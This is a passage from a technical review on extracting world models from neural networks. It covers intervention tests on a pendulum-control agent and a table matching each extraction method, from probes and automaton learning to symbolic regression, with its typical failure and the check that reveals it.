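At ten steps, the trained models beat the baseline significantly in six of the seven settings. But in all seven, their response to an intervention was less accurate than a prediction of no change. Comparing only ordinary paths would not have revealed this.

The path scores also need a reference point. Francisco and colleagues scored real pendulum simulators after altering their constants, including gravity by a factor of up to about 2.7. With the largest changes, the simulators scored about 0.59 at ten steps, close to the trained model's 0.58 in its standard setting. A model can therefore beat a memoriser and still have the physics badly wrong.

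The study tested only one kind of agent on one pendulum, and the agent, TD-MPC2, has an explicit world model that its designers trained as a simulator. The path scores also came from states like those in the agent's experience, while the interventions used pendulums spinning faster than random actions could make them. Some of the failure may therefore come from unfamiliar speeds rather than the interventions themselves. Repeating the interventions on familiar states would separate these two causes.

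### When the model and the world disagree

An extracted model may not match the world because the network learned the world wrongly, because the extraction added mistakes, or because the method missed correct information in the network. Richens and colleagues give an example of the last case, an agent that has learned accurate dynamics but plans badly. A model extracted from its choices would miss some of what it has learned, which a probe might find.

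The earlier checks help to distinguish the network's mistakes from extraction errors. If the extracted model matches the network's outputs and its responses to interventions but not the world, the mistake is probably the network's. If it matches neither the network nor the world, the analyst should suspect the extraction first. Testing one transition at a time also helps, as Lu and colleagues do with goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition probability.

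Richens and colleagues point out that even exactly correct transition probabilities generally do not show which of two variables causes the other if both change in the same step. Suppose a heater and its indicator light always come on together. A transition table can give the exact probability of this without showing whether removing the light would stop the heater.

### Choosing a check for each method

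The most useful check depends on what the analyst supplied, because assumptions supplied by the analyst are the ones most easily mistaken for findings.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What comes back | Typical failure | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive bias probe and other candidate tests | A complete candidate model | Scores for that candidate | A low score leaves the network's own states unknown | Score rival candidates on the same histories |
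| Probes with interventions | State labels and a layer | A state map for those labels | The network does not use what the probe finds | Edit the activations, and repeat on an untrained network |
| L* with a search of hidden states (Weiss and colleagues) | The tokens and a yes-or-no question | A finite automaton | Rare network errors multiply the states, or the search stops too early | Search for counterexamples, including long strings |
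| Clustering of activations (X) | The number of states and their names | A transition table | The clusters only reflect recent symbols | Cluster an untrained network, and force the wrong state |
| Street-map reconstruction | The intersections and limits on streets | Streets between them | The fitting procedure adds false streets | Run it on true routes with random errors, in several orders |
| Inference from choices (Richens and colleagues) | States, actions and goals | Transition probabilities | Uneven competence distorts the estimates | See whether each action's outcomes add up to 1 |
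| P-learning | Q-values and reward functions | A transition model | Too few goals leave several models possible | Add goals, and compare agents trained on different ones |
| Simplex search (Levinson) | A sparse autoencoder, the number of groups and the shape | Candidate belief states | Unrelated features happen to fit a triangle | Use many random groups, and compare with pairs of features |
| Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders | A question, or a model trained to write descriptions | Statements about an activation | Fluent statements that are false | Edit the description and see whether the output follows |
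| MIPS | A small recurrent network and a list of operations | A Python program | Noisy hidden vectors, or unnecessary states | Test on new inputs, and merge equivalent states |
| Decompilation to RASP (Huang and colleagues) | A small transformer and a library of operations | A program | The program matches only short inputs | Compare outputs at greater lengths |
| Program synthesis for attention heads | Sample text and a language model that writes code | One function per head | The function captures only attention to the first token | Compare replacing the head with deleting it |
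| Symbolic regression | The variables and a list of operations | A formula | The formula fits noise and changes with the sample | Refit on new samples, and run the search on data with a known law |
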